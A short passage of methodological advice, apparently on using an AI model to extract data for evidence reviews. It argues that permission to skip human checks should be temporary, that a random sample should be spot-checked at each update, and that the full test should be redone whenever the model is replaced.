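Any permission to skip the check should also be temporary. A test on recent trial reports is weak evidence of how accurately the model will extract data from scanned papers from the 1980s, and a team that updates its review every few months will keep encountering new kinds of tables. Checking a small random sample at each update would give the team some warning if accuracy declines. If the provider replaces the model, the team has to repeat the full test, because the earlier results came from a model it no longer uses.
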